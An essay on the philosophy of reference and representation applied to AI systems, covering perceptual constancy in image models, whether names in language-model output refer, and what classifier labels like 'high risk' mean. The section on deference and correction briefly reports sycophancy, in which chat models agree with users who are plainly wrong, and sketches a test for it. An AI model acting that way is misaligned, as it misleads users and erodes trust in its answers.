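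Adams and Maher doubt that perceptual constancy marks the beginning of representation. They compare it with shivering, whose function is to indicate a drop in body temperature and which can misfire, yet Burge wouldn't call it a representation. A constancy mechanism differs mainly in responding to something outside the body, and they see no reason why that should make its errors a matter of accuracy. They also point out that size constancy is imperfect. The size of the retinal image still affects the result, so people misjudge size in predictable ways. The mechanism can't correct itself, just as a window that "should be shut" needs somebody to shut it. On their view, a perceptual state represents only if it belongs to a system that can change its behaviour in response to its own errors. An image classifier whose weights no longer change would fail that test, even though its engineers can correct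 it.

Ganson, Bronner and Kerr, in *Burge’s Defense of Perceptual Content*, dispute the link between constancy and missing information. A fruit fly turns with the movement of the scene around it, so it has to distinguish that movement from the apparent movement caused by its own turning. It can do this by combining what it sees with signals from its motor commands, so it doesn't need assumptions to make up for missing information. They expect Burge to deny that this is perception, but psychologists do count the perception of direction as perception. They also argue that a state's content explains nothing if the animal would respond to the state in the same way whatever the state indicated. A rat that has learned to follow white walls to food is different, because it would stop following them if they no longer led to food.

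Burge's criterion for perception also excludes most of smell, including the smell salmon use to find the streams where they hatched. Schwarz, in *Review of Tyler Burge*, objects that this exclusion holds only by stipulation, because Burge never considers which explanations of smell might need to mention accuracy. Burge also declines to say in general terms what separates genuine constancy from the noise filtering that every sensory system does.

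These objections cast doubt on the idea that representation begins with constancy. They do less to undermine the narrower claim that, if a state is about something, constancy is evidence that it is about the object and not the pattern on the sense organ. Someone who denies that a frog represents anything can still agree that its feeding depends on the real size of its prey.

### What image-trained networks keep constant

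An image-trained network receives a grid of pixel values, which corresponds to the retinal image. Many such networks will label a dog "dog" whether it fills the photograph or occupies one corner. Size constancy requires the network to estimate how big the dog is and to keep that estimate steady as the dog's image shrinks. A network can label the dog correctly without estimating its size, so correct labeling alone isn't size constancy.

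Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested 155 models that take both images and text. They ran more than 230 experiments, mostly based on photographs and videos, and gave the models no worked examples. Shape constancy includes, for example, seeing a plate as round when it projects an ellipse at an angle, and colour constancy includes seeing a white wall as white in different lighting. Average accuracy was 72 percent for shape, 59 percent for colour and 58 percent for size, and individual models ranged from below 20 percent to above 90 percent. Accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points overall, and 13 for size, with each tenfold increase in the number of parameters.

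The averages include many small models, and the best models that Sun and colleagues name, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024. The results therefore give little idea of what current models can do. A higher score would also be hard to interpret. The frog has the capacity without a theory, but a model trained on text might lack the capacity and still answer a question about size correctly, because it has probably read that distant objects look smaller than they are. A model could also represent size correctly but misunderstand the question. Sun and colleagues leave open whether the models have real constancy or only reproduce correlations in their training data.

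In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues tested whether networks label objects by shape or texture, using images that combined the shape of one category with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. As *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) recounts, networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, more often chose the label that matched the texture, while people more often chose the one that matched the shape. This suggested that the networks' "elephant" label depended on texture as a proxy for the animal, which works in ordinary photographs because elephant skin nearly always appears with an elephant.

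Later experiments have weakened that conclusion. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tested 86 networks on conflicting images with the texture removed from the background. The networks' shape-preference scores rose consistently and substantially, although the objects' shapes had not changed. Scores on the standard images had evidently also reflected responses to the background.

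*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) tested convolutional networks, a common design for image recognition, by suppressing one kind of feature at a time instead of making two kinds compete. It found no inherent bias towards texture, but a heavy reliance on local shape, which modern training methods could reduce substantially. Models trained for remote sensing were still highly sensitive to texture. These results are approximate because suppression never removes a feature completely. A network that relies on local shapes, such as the outlines of ears and trunks, more than on how they fit together might label a jumble of elephant parts "elephant".

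Labels also don't fully show what happens inside a network. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* notes that a network can encode an object's shape in its intermediate layers even when texture determines its answer. A test of Burge's kind would therefore have to look at internal states. Researchers could show a network pictures of the 10-centimetre ball at half a metre and at one metre, and of the 5-centimetre ball at half a metre, with enough surroundings to indicate distance. A state that tracks the ball's actual width should be the same for the first two pictures and different for the third, even though the ball appears equally wide in the second and third. The network would also have to use that state, for instance to judge whether the ball fits through a gap.

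A network could pass this test without representing any principle of optics, and being able to recite those principles wouldn't help it pass. If Burge is right, referring to an object doesn't require grasping a theory of objects, but it does require some way of separating the object from its appearances. For a model that takes in only text, the appearances are the wordings used to describe the object. A state about one particular bridge should therefore stay the same when the description of that bridge changes, and shouldn't respond when the same words describe another bridge.

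## A person's name in a language model's output

Suppose a language model writes, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." Kurt Gödel proved that, so the sentence looks false. But it is a false sentence about Giuseppe Peano, the Italian mathematician, only if the name "Peano" refers to him. A model that learns only from text has had no contact with Peano except through sentences that contain his name.

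A name is an easier case than an internal state, because people were using "Peano" to refer to Peano long before any model printed it. Perhaps the model only has to avoid breaking the connection they made between the name and the man.

### From the man to the printed name

The proposed connection starts with Peano's parents, who named him. Relatives, colleagues and students picked up the name, and some of them wrote about him. Later writers who never met him learned the name from those texts and used it in textbooks, encyclopedias and web pages. A company collected such pages, and a training algorithm adjusted a model's weights to predict the words in them. A user then asks the model about incompleteness, and it prints "Peano".

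The causal chain from a person to the web pages that name them is the kind Kripke described for human speakers. Philosophers disagree about whether the name still refers to that person after the remaining steps, from the text to the model's weights and from the weights to its output.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that a name in a language model's output may refer to a person. They imagine ants at a picnic whose tracks in the sand happen to look like a false sentence about Peano. Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence to someone. It is the only sentence he has read about Peano. He couldn't tell Peano from Gödel, and his one substantial belief about Peano is really true of Gödel. Yet Luke has said something false about Peano, while the ants have said nothing. Knowledge of Peano can't explain the difference, since Luke has almost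 none. Mandelkern and Linzen think the explanation is that Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano himself.

A model that learned from the same false sentence would be in much the same position as Luke. Critics object that a model receives only strings of symbols, and that strings don't determine what they refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that these strings have histories, which can settle what a word refers to even for someone who knows nothing about those histories. Luke would wrongly trace his use of "Peano" back to the person who proved incompleteness, but the name still refers to Peano when he uses it.

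They also describe Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and sends messages in response to his brainwaves. Izzy gradually becomes fluent, and when he writes the sentence about Peano, most people would say he has referred to Peano. If so, contact through text alone can be enough for reference. But because Izzy is human, readers will naturally assume that he wants to talk to whoever is on the other side of the screen, which they may not assume about a model.

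Mandelkern and Linzen conclude only that the history of the text a model learns from "may suffice" for its words to refer. In their view, this depends on whether the model belongs to the speech community, and the evidence that it does is that it converses much as members do. Someone might also require members to draw the usual inferences, such as from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree". A text-trained model should be able to meet this requirement, since connections between words are what it is best placed to learn. Their claim is about the name in the model's output, and they leave aside whether the model itself refers to Peano, as a speaker would.

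### What it takes to borrow a name

If someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark, their new use of the name doesn't refer to the emperor. To exclude cases like this, Kripke required people who learn a name to intend to keep its existing reference.

This requirement can't mean that speakers must intend to refer to whoever fits their beliefs, because Luke would then have referred to Gödel. Mandelkern and Linzen find a weaker version more plausible, in which speakers intend a word to refer to whatever its history in their community has made it refer to. Children use names successfully without thinking about communities or reference, so the intention would have to be implicit. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have such an intention.

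In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch assumes that models have no mental states but argues that they can refer with a name without intending to follow other people's use of it. People use familiar names automatically, so they can't need a new intention to conform each time. Once someone has learned a name, it is enough that they don't decide to use it differently, and a system without intentions can't decide that. When someone first borrows a name, however, something has to make their future uses continue the earlier ones. A person does this by intending to follow other people's use, but Koch says training does it for a model, because developers build language models to apply words as the training text does. The model therefore has no opportunity to give the name to something else, such as an aardvark. Koch accepts that this depends on the design, since someone could train a system to depart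 from human usage.

Koch extends the argument from names to "paradigm terms", which people introduce through samples and apply to everything of the same type. "Water", for example, applies to whatever is the same liquid as the samples. Koch includes words for natural kinds, such as gold, tigers and electrons, and for social kinds, such as money and point guards. A model inherits the reference that people have already fixed, so it doesn't have to find the samples. The argument doesn't obviously extend to words such as "if", which nobody introduced by pointing at samples. It does allow for names introduced in conversation with a model. If a user mentions her neighbour Rosa, the chatbot's "Rosa" can refer to the neighbour, though normally only within that chat.

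*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* objects that Koch misdescribes training, which treats people's posts as data about word sequences and not as sentences. Similarly, what Kant meant by his sentences wouldn't matter to someone counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books.

Unlike a person who counts words and ends up with a number, a language model prints the words themselves, in the kinds of places where people put them when they were talking about Peano. A photocopier doesn't treat sentences as sentences, but Lederman and Mahowald point out in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that if a page about Shakespeare blew into one by accident, the name on the copy would still refer to him. They call this derivative reference, because it depends on an original that somebody wrote. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025)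 cites both their paper and Pepp (2025) on this idea.

Unlike photocopiers, models also write sentences that appear nowhere in their training text. A program that copied single words at random might occasionally produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564" by chance, but Lederman and Mahowald think the string as a whole would mean nothing. A language model's output, however, depends on whether people could understand its training text, since a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. They argue that a model's new sentence can therefore inherit meaning too, even when it is false.

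### The case for requiring intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject all of this. They argue that words have literal meaning only when someone produces them with certain intentions, and that language models can't have those intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin their argument for requiring intentions with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Her listeners would naturally take her to mean the cricket bat, which would make her remark true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would nevertheless call it false, because she meant the animal. They then generalise, noting that a "boot" is footwear in Canada but can also be part of a car in Britain, and that any string of letters could have meant almost anything in some possible language. They conclude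 that a speaker's attitudes are always needed to connect her words to one set of conventions.

Sita's mistake suggests that her intention settles which kind of bat she means, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye also describe a case in which it doesn't. Sita overhears a remark about a bat, can't tell which kind the speaker meant, and later reports, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." The meaning of her report depends on the earlier speaker's intentions, and she may not know what she has reported. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think this is rare in human speech, but on the inherited-reference view it is the normal case for a model. Their argument then also needs the claim that deferring to earlier speakers itself takes an intention. Kripke said it did, but he was writing about people, who might otherwise give a name they had heard to something else, such as an aardvark.

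Names shared by many people are another difficulty. On one externalist proposal, a name refers to the main source of the information a system has stored under it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If most of a model's training text about "Muhammad" concerned a famous boxer, the model would refer to the boxer even when telling a different Muhammad his credit score.

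This is a problem if a name must have one referent across everything a model prints, but less of one if we ask where each occurrence of the name came from. In the message about the credit score, the name presumably came from the customer's record, and a different record would have led to a different name. The same approach might help with "a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly". Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that there is no fact about which kind of bat a model means by this, and that readers simply pretend a competent speaker wrote it. But suppose the model's answer would have changed if its training texts about animals had been removed, but not if those about cricket had been. The word's history would then give us a reason to say that "bat" refers to the animal, whatever the model did or didn't intend.

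### Whether a model could have the intentions

The intentions that Hattiangadi and Schoubye require needn't be conscious or expressible in words. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the piece of equipment. If her thought about the animal leads her to speak, then she implicitly intends to talk about the animal. They give several reasons why models lack anything similar:

- Models process tokens, which needn't be meaningful units, and the letters "bat" get the same vector whatever they mean.
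- A network of the same design can be trained on proteins or brain scans, and nothing tells it that its vectors stand for language.
- Training teaches a model to predict tokens, so any implicit beliefs it has are about tokens.
- A model picks its words partly at random, and so may give inconsistent answers to the same question.

The point about vectors is true only at the start of processing. The network's later layers combine the vector for "bat" with information from the surrounding words, so its activations differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. If one pattern leads the model to print "wings" and another "wicket", it has two internal states that explain two kinds of output. That is much of what Hattiangadi and Schoubye require of an implicit intention. They could reply that neither state is a concept of a bat, because both encode only statistics about tokens, but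 that would assume an answer to the question in dispute, which is whether such states are about anything besides tokens.

If a model gives inconsistent answers about a person, that is better evidence that it lacks stable beliefs about the person than that the name it uses doesn't refer to them. For example, someone who guesses a different birthplace for Peano every day is still guessing about Peano.

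Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. They suppose that its texts have the same statistical properties as ours, so a model trained on them would end up with the same weights and produce the same outputs. They conclude that models respond to the statistics of text and not, as Lederman and Mahowald claim, to whether people can understand it. However, speakers of English* can understand their own texts, so the example changes what the text means without making it unintelligible.

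An externalist would also expect the outputs to match. Like the arthritis patient and his double, two models with identical weights could both print "Peano" but refer to different things, because their training text came from different communities.

### Reference from the designers' intentions

Perhaps the intentions that matter belong to the people who built the model. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* defends this view with the case of a father and son, both called Samuel, who share an email account. Their bank's computer sends a message addressed to "Samuel". No employee has either of them in mind, but the name refers to only one of them, because the bank and its customers share a practice of using names on forms to stand for particular people. Similarly, a thermostat can display something true because its makers designed it to show the temperature. ChatGPT's developers designed it to give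 true and relevant answers, so its sentences can be true or false even if it has no intentions of its own.

This explains how a machine without intentions can produce a false sentence. It has more trouble with the name "Peano", because *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* suggests that ChatGPT treats names roughly as detailed descriptions. Suppose a model's training text contained nothing about Peano except claims that are really true of Gödel. A description built from those claims would pick out Gödel, so "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" would come out true. Luke's case was supposed to show that names don't work like this. The designers' wish for true answers doesn't help, since it would favour reading the sentence as being about Gödel. If the name refers through a chain back to Peano instead, the sentence is about Peano and is false, which is the right result.

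The essay's evidence against Koch is also rather weak. It quotes ChatGPT's account of how it works. According to ChatGPT's output when asked, that account reproduces public descriptions of its training. Those descriptions don't establish whether training preserves reference.

Lederman and Mahowald raise another difficulty for the view that designers' intentions give a model's output its meaning. Suppose one team builds a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another team builds the same model as a chatbot. On this view, a sentence from the chatbot would mean something, but the identical sentence from the other model wouldn't. This seems odd, since the two models have the same training text, weights and output. An account based on the history of the words would imply that either both sentences mean something or neither does.

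### A name that nobody had used before

Inheritance from earlier text can't explain how a name refers if no earlier text used it for the same thing. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for that person, and give true facts without revealing who it was. The model wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. But if the model did make up the name, nobody in the training text had called him that, so the model had no reference to inherit.

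Lederman and Mahowald think a second task makes the problem sharper. A model draws a picture out of keyboard characters, names parts of it, and uses those names to describe it. They don't report testing this, but they expect models to manage it. Nobody could have referred to those parts before, because the parts didn't exist until the model printed them.

Other human intentions might explain how the name refers. Lederman and Mahowald consider the intentions of people who gave feedback during training, but expect that models trained without such feedback could do the task too. The user who wrote the prompt might intend the new name to refer to whoever the text describes, but Lederman and Mahowald think the name would still refer if a random process had produced the same prompt. They find it more promising to appeal to readers, who can learn something from the answer. But people could also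 learn about the weather from a frog that had evolved to make a croak that sounded like "rain" only on nights before rain, and the frog wouldn't be using the English word.

Lederman and Mahowald therefore consider the possibility that models have intentions after all. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation must predict behaviour accurately across many situations and be easy to use. Saying that an apple wants to fall fails this test, because we can't use it to predict when the apple will want to fall. Now suppose someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history. We could calculate with billions of weights to predict that the model will say Lu teaches students and reads French, but it is much easier to suppose that the model believes what it was told. If this is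 enough for belief and intention, a model can intend to call Robespierre "Marion Starlight", just as a novelist could.

They offer this as some evidence, but not proof, that models have such attitudes. They also have some sympathy for the view that most of what a model writes has inherited meaning, but that the names it coins don't refer.

The Robespierre example may not need a new theory, because Kripke allowed people to introduce a name with a description. The words in the model's description already refer, so the description might give "Marion Starlight" a referent. But Saint-Just and Couthon also served on the Committee of Public Safety and were executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. If the name refers to Robespierre rather than one of them, either the rest of the description or something inside the model has to single him out. It may also be that nothing in the model picks out one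 person, and that its description roughly fits several.

Researchers could investigate this by finding the model's activations that usually accompany Robespierre, replacing them with those for Saint-Just while the model is writing about Marion Starlight, and checking whether the facts it then gives change to match. If the facts did change, the made-up name would depend on an internal state that normally goes with Robespierre. But that state isn't a word that people have passed down, so it would still be unclear what makes it refer to him.

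### Deference and correction

Patrick Butlin gives a different reason to think that some of these systems could share human concepts. As Mandelkern and Linzen note, he thinks externalism can show that chatbots' words refer, but not that language models' words do. A system that only continues text has a task concerning words, whereas a medical chatbot has to diagnose patients, so it must keep track of things such as rashes and headaches. It has never had a headache, but that may be another case of incomplete understanding, like the arthritis patient's. It might still share the concept of a headache by using other people's word, provided it adjusts its use to match that of people who know more. The distinction between chatbots and language models is less sharp now that many chatbots are language models with further training.

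A model can conform to other people's use of a word both in training and in conversation. During training, each prediction error moves the model's use of the word towards its use in the text. The model therefore conforms to whoever wrote the text, and experts wrote only some of it. If most of the text described arthritis as spreading to the thigh, the model would learn to do the same. In a conversation, a correction changes the model's activations but usually not its weights, so the effect may disappear when the chat ends.

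A change of answer in a conversation isn't necessarily deference. The patient accepted his doctor's correction, but he presumably wouldn't have believed a stranger who told him that arthritis was a disease of trees. Chat models sometimes agree with users who are plainly wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. If a model says "You're right, I apologise" to both the doctor and the stranger, it is agreeing with whoever spoke last rather than deferring to the doctor's knowledge.

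To test whether a model that accepts a correction is only agreeing with the user, an experimenter could collect cases in which the model uses "arthritis" correctly and cases in which it misuses the word. A simulated user would then object to every answer with equal confidence. If the model gave up its mistakes and kept its correct uses, it would be responding to something besides the objection. If it gave up both, it would only be agreeing. The experimenter should also ask follow-up questions, because a model might apologise for saying that arthritis can occur in the thigh and then recommend an arthritis treatment for a thigh. A user who says, "In this chat, let's use 'arthritis' for thigh pain as well" is proposing a new meaning, so a model that goes along hasn't made a mistake about arthritis.

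Even a model that kept only its correct uses of "arthritis" might do so because it had learned the facts about arthritis well, not because it gave weight to experts. A word that was not in the model's training data would be a better test. A specialist and a passer-by could give conflicting corrections, and the experimenter could check whether the model followed the specialist even when the passer-by spoke last.

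As with the arthritis patient, this kind of deference would be evidence that a model uses a word as part of a shared language, but it wouldn't determine what the word refers to. A name also seems to keep referring even when its user is too easily persuaded. If someone persuaded Luke that Peano was a kind of pasta, Luke would be wrong about Peano, and the same could be true of a model that agreed with everything its users said.

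## A credit classifier's "high risk" label

A credit classifier sorts credit applicants by how likely they are to repay. If it prints the words "high risk", they may inherit their meaning from people's earlier use of them, as a printed name does. But the classifier can instead output a number such as 0.8, which nobody had used to describe a borrower before. If that number means that someone is a high risk, this is probably because of how people labelled the cases the classifier learned from.

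*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) discusses an imaginary system called SmartCredit. A bank rejects Lucie's mortgage application because SmartCredit scored her 550 on a scale from 1 to 1,000. She asks what the number means, and the bank replies that it represents her creditworthiness. She then asks what makes the number represent that.

### From naming to labelling

Reading an ordinary program's code might answer Lucie's second question. Suppose a short program prints "5009 is a prime number" after dividing 5009 by every whole number from 2 to 5008 and always getting a remainder. A prime number is one that leaves a remainder in every such division, so the program's steps explain what its output means. But SmartCredit's score comes from about 150,000 weighted connections, and following Lucie's data through them reveals only arithmetic. With different training cases, the same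 starting network could have learned to predict people's political affiliation. Cappelen and Dever therefore look for the meaning of the score in SmartCredit's history, as Kripke did with names.

Kripke's account, as it stands, doesn't fit SmartCredit. SmartCredit has never pointed at a risky borrower or picked one out with a description, and it has no intention to use a term as people do. Cappelen and Dever think the theories are at fault, because philosophers developed them by studying human beings and mistook some human peculiarities for requirements of reference. For example, a theory might hold that someone's visual experience represents a snake because ancestors who could recognise snakes survived. A classifier has no ancestors, but something else in its past might play the same role. The difficulty is to generalise the theory enough to include machines without reducing it to the empty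 claim that content depends on some relation to the surroundings.

Cappelen and Dever propose that training takes the place of Kripke's initial naming and ties SmartCredit's output to a property. People label past applicants "high risk" or "low risk", and a scoring function measures how far the network's outputs are from those labels. After enough training to improve the score, the output expresses high risk because the training scored it against that property. They call this "AI anchoring". It means the output can be wrong, since an applicant either has the property or doesn't, whatever SmartCredit calculates.

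However, it isn't obvious which property the labels pick out. Cappelen and Dever imagine a programmer, Pat, who labels the people in old bank records who defaulted "high risk". By mistake, she gives the same label to three people, A, B and C, who repaid their loans. If the classifier's output refers to whatever all the cases with that label have in common, it refers to being either a high risk or one of A, B and C. It seems better to say it refers to the property Pat meant to mark. But suppose she also invents some applicants to get more data. There are no facts about whether invented people would have repaid, so their labels record only what Pat thinks.

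Even perfect records of who defaulted don't establish who was a high risk, because a careful borrower can default after a car accident and a reckless one can repay through luck. All the people Pat correctly labelled "high risk" did default, but some of them may have been good risks when they applied. In the story Lucie hears, the labels come from human credit assessors instead, which adds the problem that the assessors may be wrong.

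The choice of scoring function may also affect what the label refers to. Suppose SmartCredit assigns a probability of 0.01 to an applicant's being high risk, and she is high risk. The Brier score, which squares the error, gives a penalty of 0.99², or about 0.98. If the probability were 0.001 instead, the Brier penalty would be less than 2 percent higher, while the log-loss, using logarithms to base 10, would rise from 2 to 3, or by 50 percent. Training with log-loss therefore discourages confident mistakes more strongly. Cappelen and Dever imagine that SmartCredit makes many such mistakes about people who speculate in bitcoin. If the output refers to the simplest property that scores well, that property might then be "high risk" under one measure and "bitcoin speculator, or high risk for some other reason" under the other.

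To choose between such readings, they adapt a principle from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who thinks the right account of reference is the one that credits a speaker with the most knowledge. Their version favors the account that gives the most knowledge to the people using the system. The wider reading makes SmartCredit right more often if many applicants speculate in bitcoin, while the narrower one is more informative to the bank if few do. But this makes the label's content depend on the bank's customers and plans. A bank could apparently turn some of SmartCredit's errors into correct answers by moving to a city with more speculators, without any change to the system or its training.

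### Two rules that fit the same labels

Suppose SmartCredit trains on 10,000 past applicants, of whom 1,000 defaulted. It might learn a rule that flags people whose repayments would take more than 40 percent of their income, or one that flags everyone in certain postcodes. If both rules flag exactly the 1,000 people who defaulted and assign the same probabilities, they have the same loss, the error that training is designed to reduce. The labels then give no reason to prefer either rule. Which one the network learns will depend on other things, such as its random starting weights and which rule is easier for that kind of network to compute.

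Now suppose the rules differ in 100 cases, and the income rule is right in all of them. Fifty people in the flagged postcodes repaid their loans, and fifty people elsewhere defaulted. The postcode rule classifies 9,900 of the 10,000 applicants correctly, so its accuracy is one percentage point lower. The difference in loss can be proportionally much larger. If each rule assigns a probability of 0.99 to its prediction, a correct prediction adds −ln(0.99), or about 0.01, to the total loss, and a wrong one adds −ln(0.01), or about 4.6. The average loss is then 0.010 for the income rule and 0.056 for the postcode rule.

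This pushes training towards the income rule, provided the network can compute it. But if applicants had misreported their incomes and the income rule made 200 mistakes, training would favour the postcodes.

A low loss doesn't show which rule a network has learned. High accuracy on new applicants doesn't either, if postcodes and defaults are also correlated among them. The bank could find out more by changing only the postcode on real applications and checking whether the output changes.

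Suppose it does change. We could say that SmartCredit's output is about high risk and is wrong in 100 cases, or that it is about living in certain postcodes and is never wrong. The result of the bank's test is the same either way. If anchoring is right, the output is about risk, because training scored it against defaults. Similarly, when a doctor diagnoses measles from a rash alone, her word "measles" refers to the disease, even though she detects only the rash. An intermediate state inside SmartCredit might still be about postcodes, as the doctor's perception is about the rash. The selected-function account is less clear here, because training kept the state for carrying information about default, but the state carried that information only by tracking postcodes.

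Someone at the bank might reply that the output can be good evidence of default without meaning anything. Cappelen and Dever answer with a detector that has learned to flash at photographs of stop signs. Its training shows only that it responds to some property, S, which most of the stop-sign photographs had and most of the others lacked. S might be a pattern of pixels too complicated for any human to grasp. Small changes to an image, sometimes too slight for people to see, can make such systems give a different answer, so an image can have S without showing a stop sign, or show a stop sign without having S.

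This is a good reason not to assume that the detector is reliable, but it applies equally if the flash does refer to stop signs. Lucie gains little from learning that her score is about her creditworthiness if the score is a poor guide to it. Reference adds a standard for calling the detector's answers mistakes. The bank could perhaps get such a standard from its own purposes, since it wanted to find defaulters and the system missed some.

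### Pneumonia and the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) documents a real case of proxy learning. The researchers trained networks on chest X-rays from two American institutions, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia was labeled in 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2 percent of the NIH images. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

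The network trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but 0.815 on images from a third source, in Indiana. Its AUC was only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. This suggests that much of its success on the combined set came from telling the two sources apart. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, using no other information, would have given an AUC of 0.861. A separate network could identify the source of more than 99.9 percent of the images from each place, partly from features such as the markers that show left and right.

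A network can detect the hospital, but this doesn't prove that the pneumonia network used it. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each source. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on images from its own sources. When one source had about ten times the rate of the other, the network did better on new images from those sources, but not in Indiana. This is strong evidence that the network had learned to use the hospital as a proxy, though Zech and colleagues couldn't rule out other differences between the sources.

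More recent work has found the same kind of problem in larger models. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) studied MedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and reports. They trained probes on its image network to detect a collapsed lung. Doctors often treat this with a chest drain, so a drain is a sign that someone has already made the diagnosis. The final probe's AUC was 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without them. An earlier network they cite had a much larger gap, with AUCs of 0.940 and 0.770. They conclude that MedCLIP shows signs of proxy learning, but the evidence is modest. Of five images they inspected, three had a drain but were labelled as having none.

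*RoentMod* (2025) describes a test more like changing the postcode on an application. It used a generative model to add signs of one disease to X-rays that showed none, then checked what diagnostic models predicted for other diseases. Those predictions changed in every model tested. For example, adding fluid in the lungs changed the predicted probability of a hernia. Some diseases occur together, so not every change is a mistake, and the editing may have altered more of the image than intended. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026), a model prompted to tell normal X-rays from abnormal ones relied partly on "wiring", such as pacemaker wires, which shows that a doctor already suspected the patient was ill.

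Some networks may not depend on such proxies. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) reports that Zhang removed most of the information about hospitals from the features of a model trained on tissue images. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for identifying disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. The review also warns that a hospital can carry real information, for instance because it treats sicker patients. Postcodes may likewise carry real information about default, so a bank that removed them could lose some accuracy.

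### Changing the answer or changing the subject

When a doctor starts sorting her patients differently, she may have changed her mind about who has a disease, or she may have started using the disease's name for something else. Similarly, if the bank retrains SmartCredit and Lucie moves from "high risk" to "low risk", we can ask whether its assessment of Lucie has changed or the label now means something else.

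Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, raised a similar question about scientific revolutions. Ptolemy classed the sun as a planet but not the earth, and Copernicus did the reverse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, Kuhn concluded that the two theories use "planet" with different meanings and for different sets of things. He called such theories incommensurable, meaning they have no common measure. If he was right, Copernicus's statement that the earth is a planet doesn't simply contradict Ptolemy's view that it isn't.

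In *Thomas Kuhn and the Causal Theory of Reference*, McDowell traces a reply based on the causal theory of reference through Putnam, Levin and Sankey. If contact with samples fixes what a term refers to, two theories can disagree about the same thing even if they describe it in completely different ways. Sankey adds that the theories can still agree or disagree even if their terms refer to only some of the same things.

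Kuhn accepted part of this. As McDowell explains, Kuhn thought the causal theory worked well for gold, because people went on using the word for the same samples after they learned its atomic number. He also thought it could trace Mars or the sun through the Copernican revolution, but not the *kind* planet, because what it takes to be a planet had changed. In another of his examples, being liquid was essential to what chemists called "water" in 1750, whereas H₂O includes ice and steam. Kuhn called such a change a "redubbing", in which people in effect name the kind again. If he is right, the causal theory doesn't show by itself that the subject has stayed the same, because we also have to know whether a redubbing took place.

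For SmartCredit, we can often tell from the bank's records whether a new version corrects the old one or applies "high risk" to something else. Lucie is like Mars, because both versions process an application from the same woman. If the bank adds thousands of new cases, still labelled by whether the borrower defaulted, and the link between postcodes and default breaks down, then the old version was wrong about Lucie and the new one corrects it. If the bank instead relabels every case by whether the loan lost money, it has redubbed its label. A borrower who defaulted only after years of paying interest and late fees might then move from "high risk" to "low risk" without either version being wrong about him.

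Such a change needn't make the two versions incommensurable in Kuhn's sense. He held that no two kind terms in one theory can overlap unless one kind includes the other, as "animal" includes "dog", because the same object would otherwise fall under conflicting laws. "Defaulted" and "lost the bank money" overlap without such a conflict, and a bank can record both about the same borrower. Kuhn also held that incommensurable theories can be compared, even after a scientific revolution. He thought a historian has to learn the old vocabulary as a second language instead of translating it.

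The hardest cases are systems that adjust their own categories after training. Cappelen and Dever imagine a cancer detector that does this and comes to disagree with many of its original labels. It might have become better at detecting cancer than the people who labelled the cases. It might have found a more useful medical category that cuts across what we call cancer. Or it might have started tracking some medically irrelevant feature of the blood. They think Kripke's model doesn't settle whether the detector's outputs are still about cancer, and that there may be no answer until people decide how to use such systems.

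That seems plausible if the detector has found a better category. People could call the new category "cancer", or keep that word for the old category and introduce another for the new one. It is less plausible if the detector has drifted, because calling it drift assumes the detector was supposed to keep tracking cancer.

### Contents that no human concept matches

Perhaps a system's output could also be about something for which people have no concept. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever describe a community in which people are dying younger and nobody knows why. A system searches medical records, weather data, crime reports and other data, and picks out a single factor present in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor might be an undiscovered disease, or it might fit none of our categories, leaving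 us struggling to say even what sort of thing it was. In the second case, the output would have what they call alien content.

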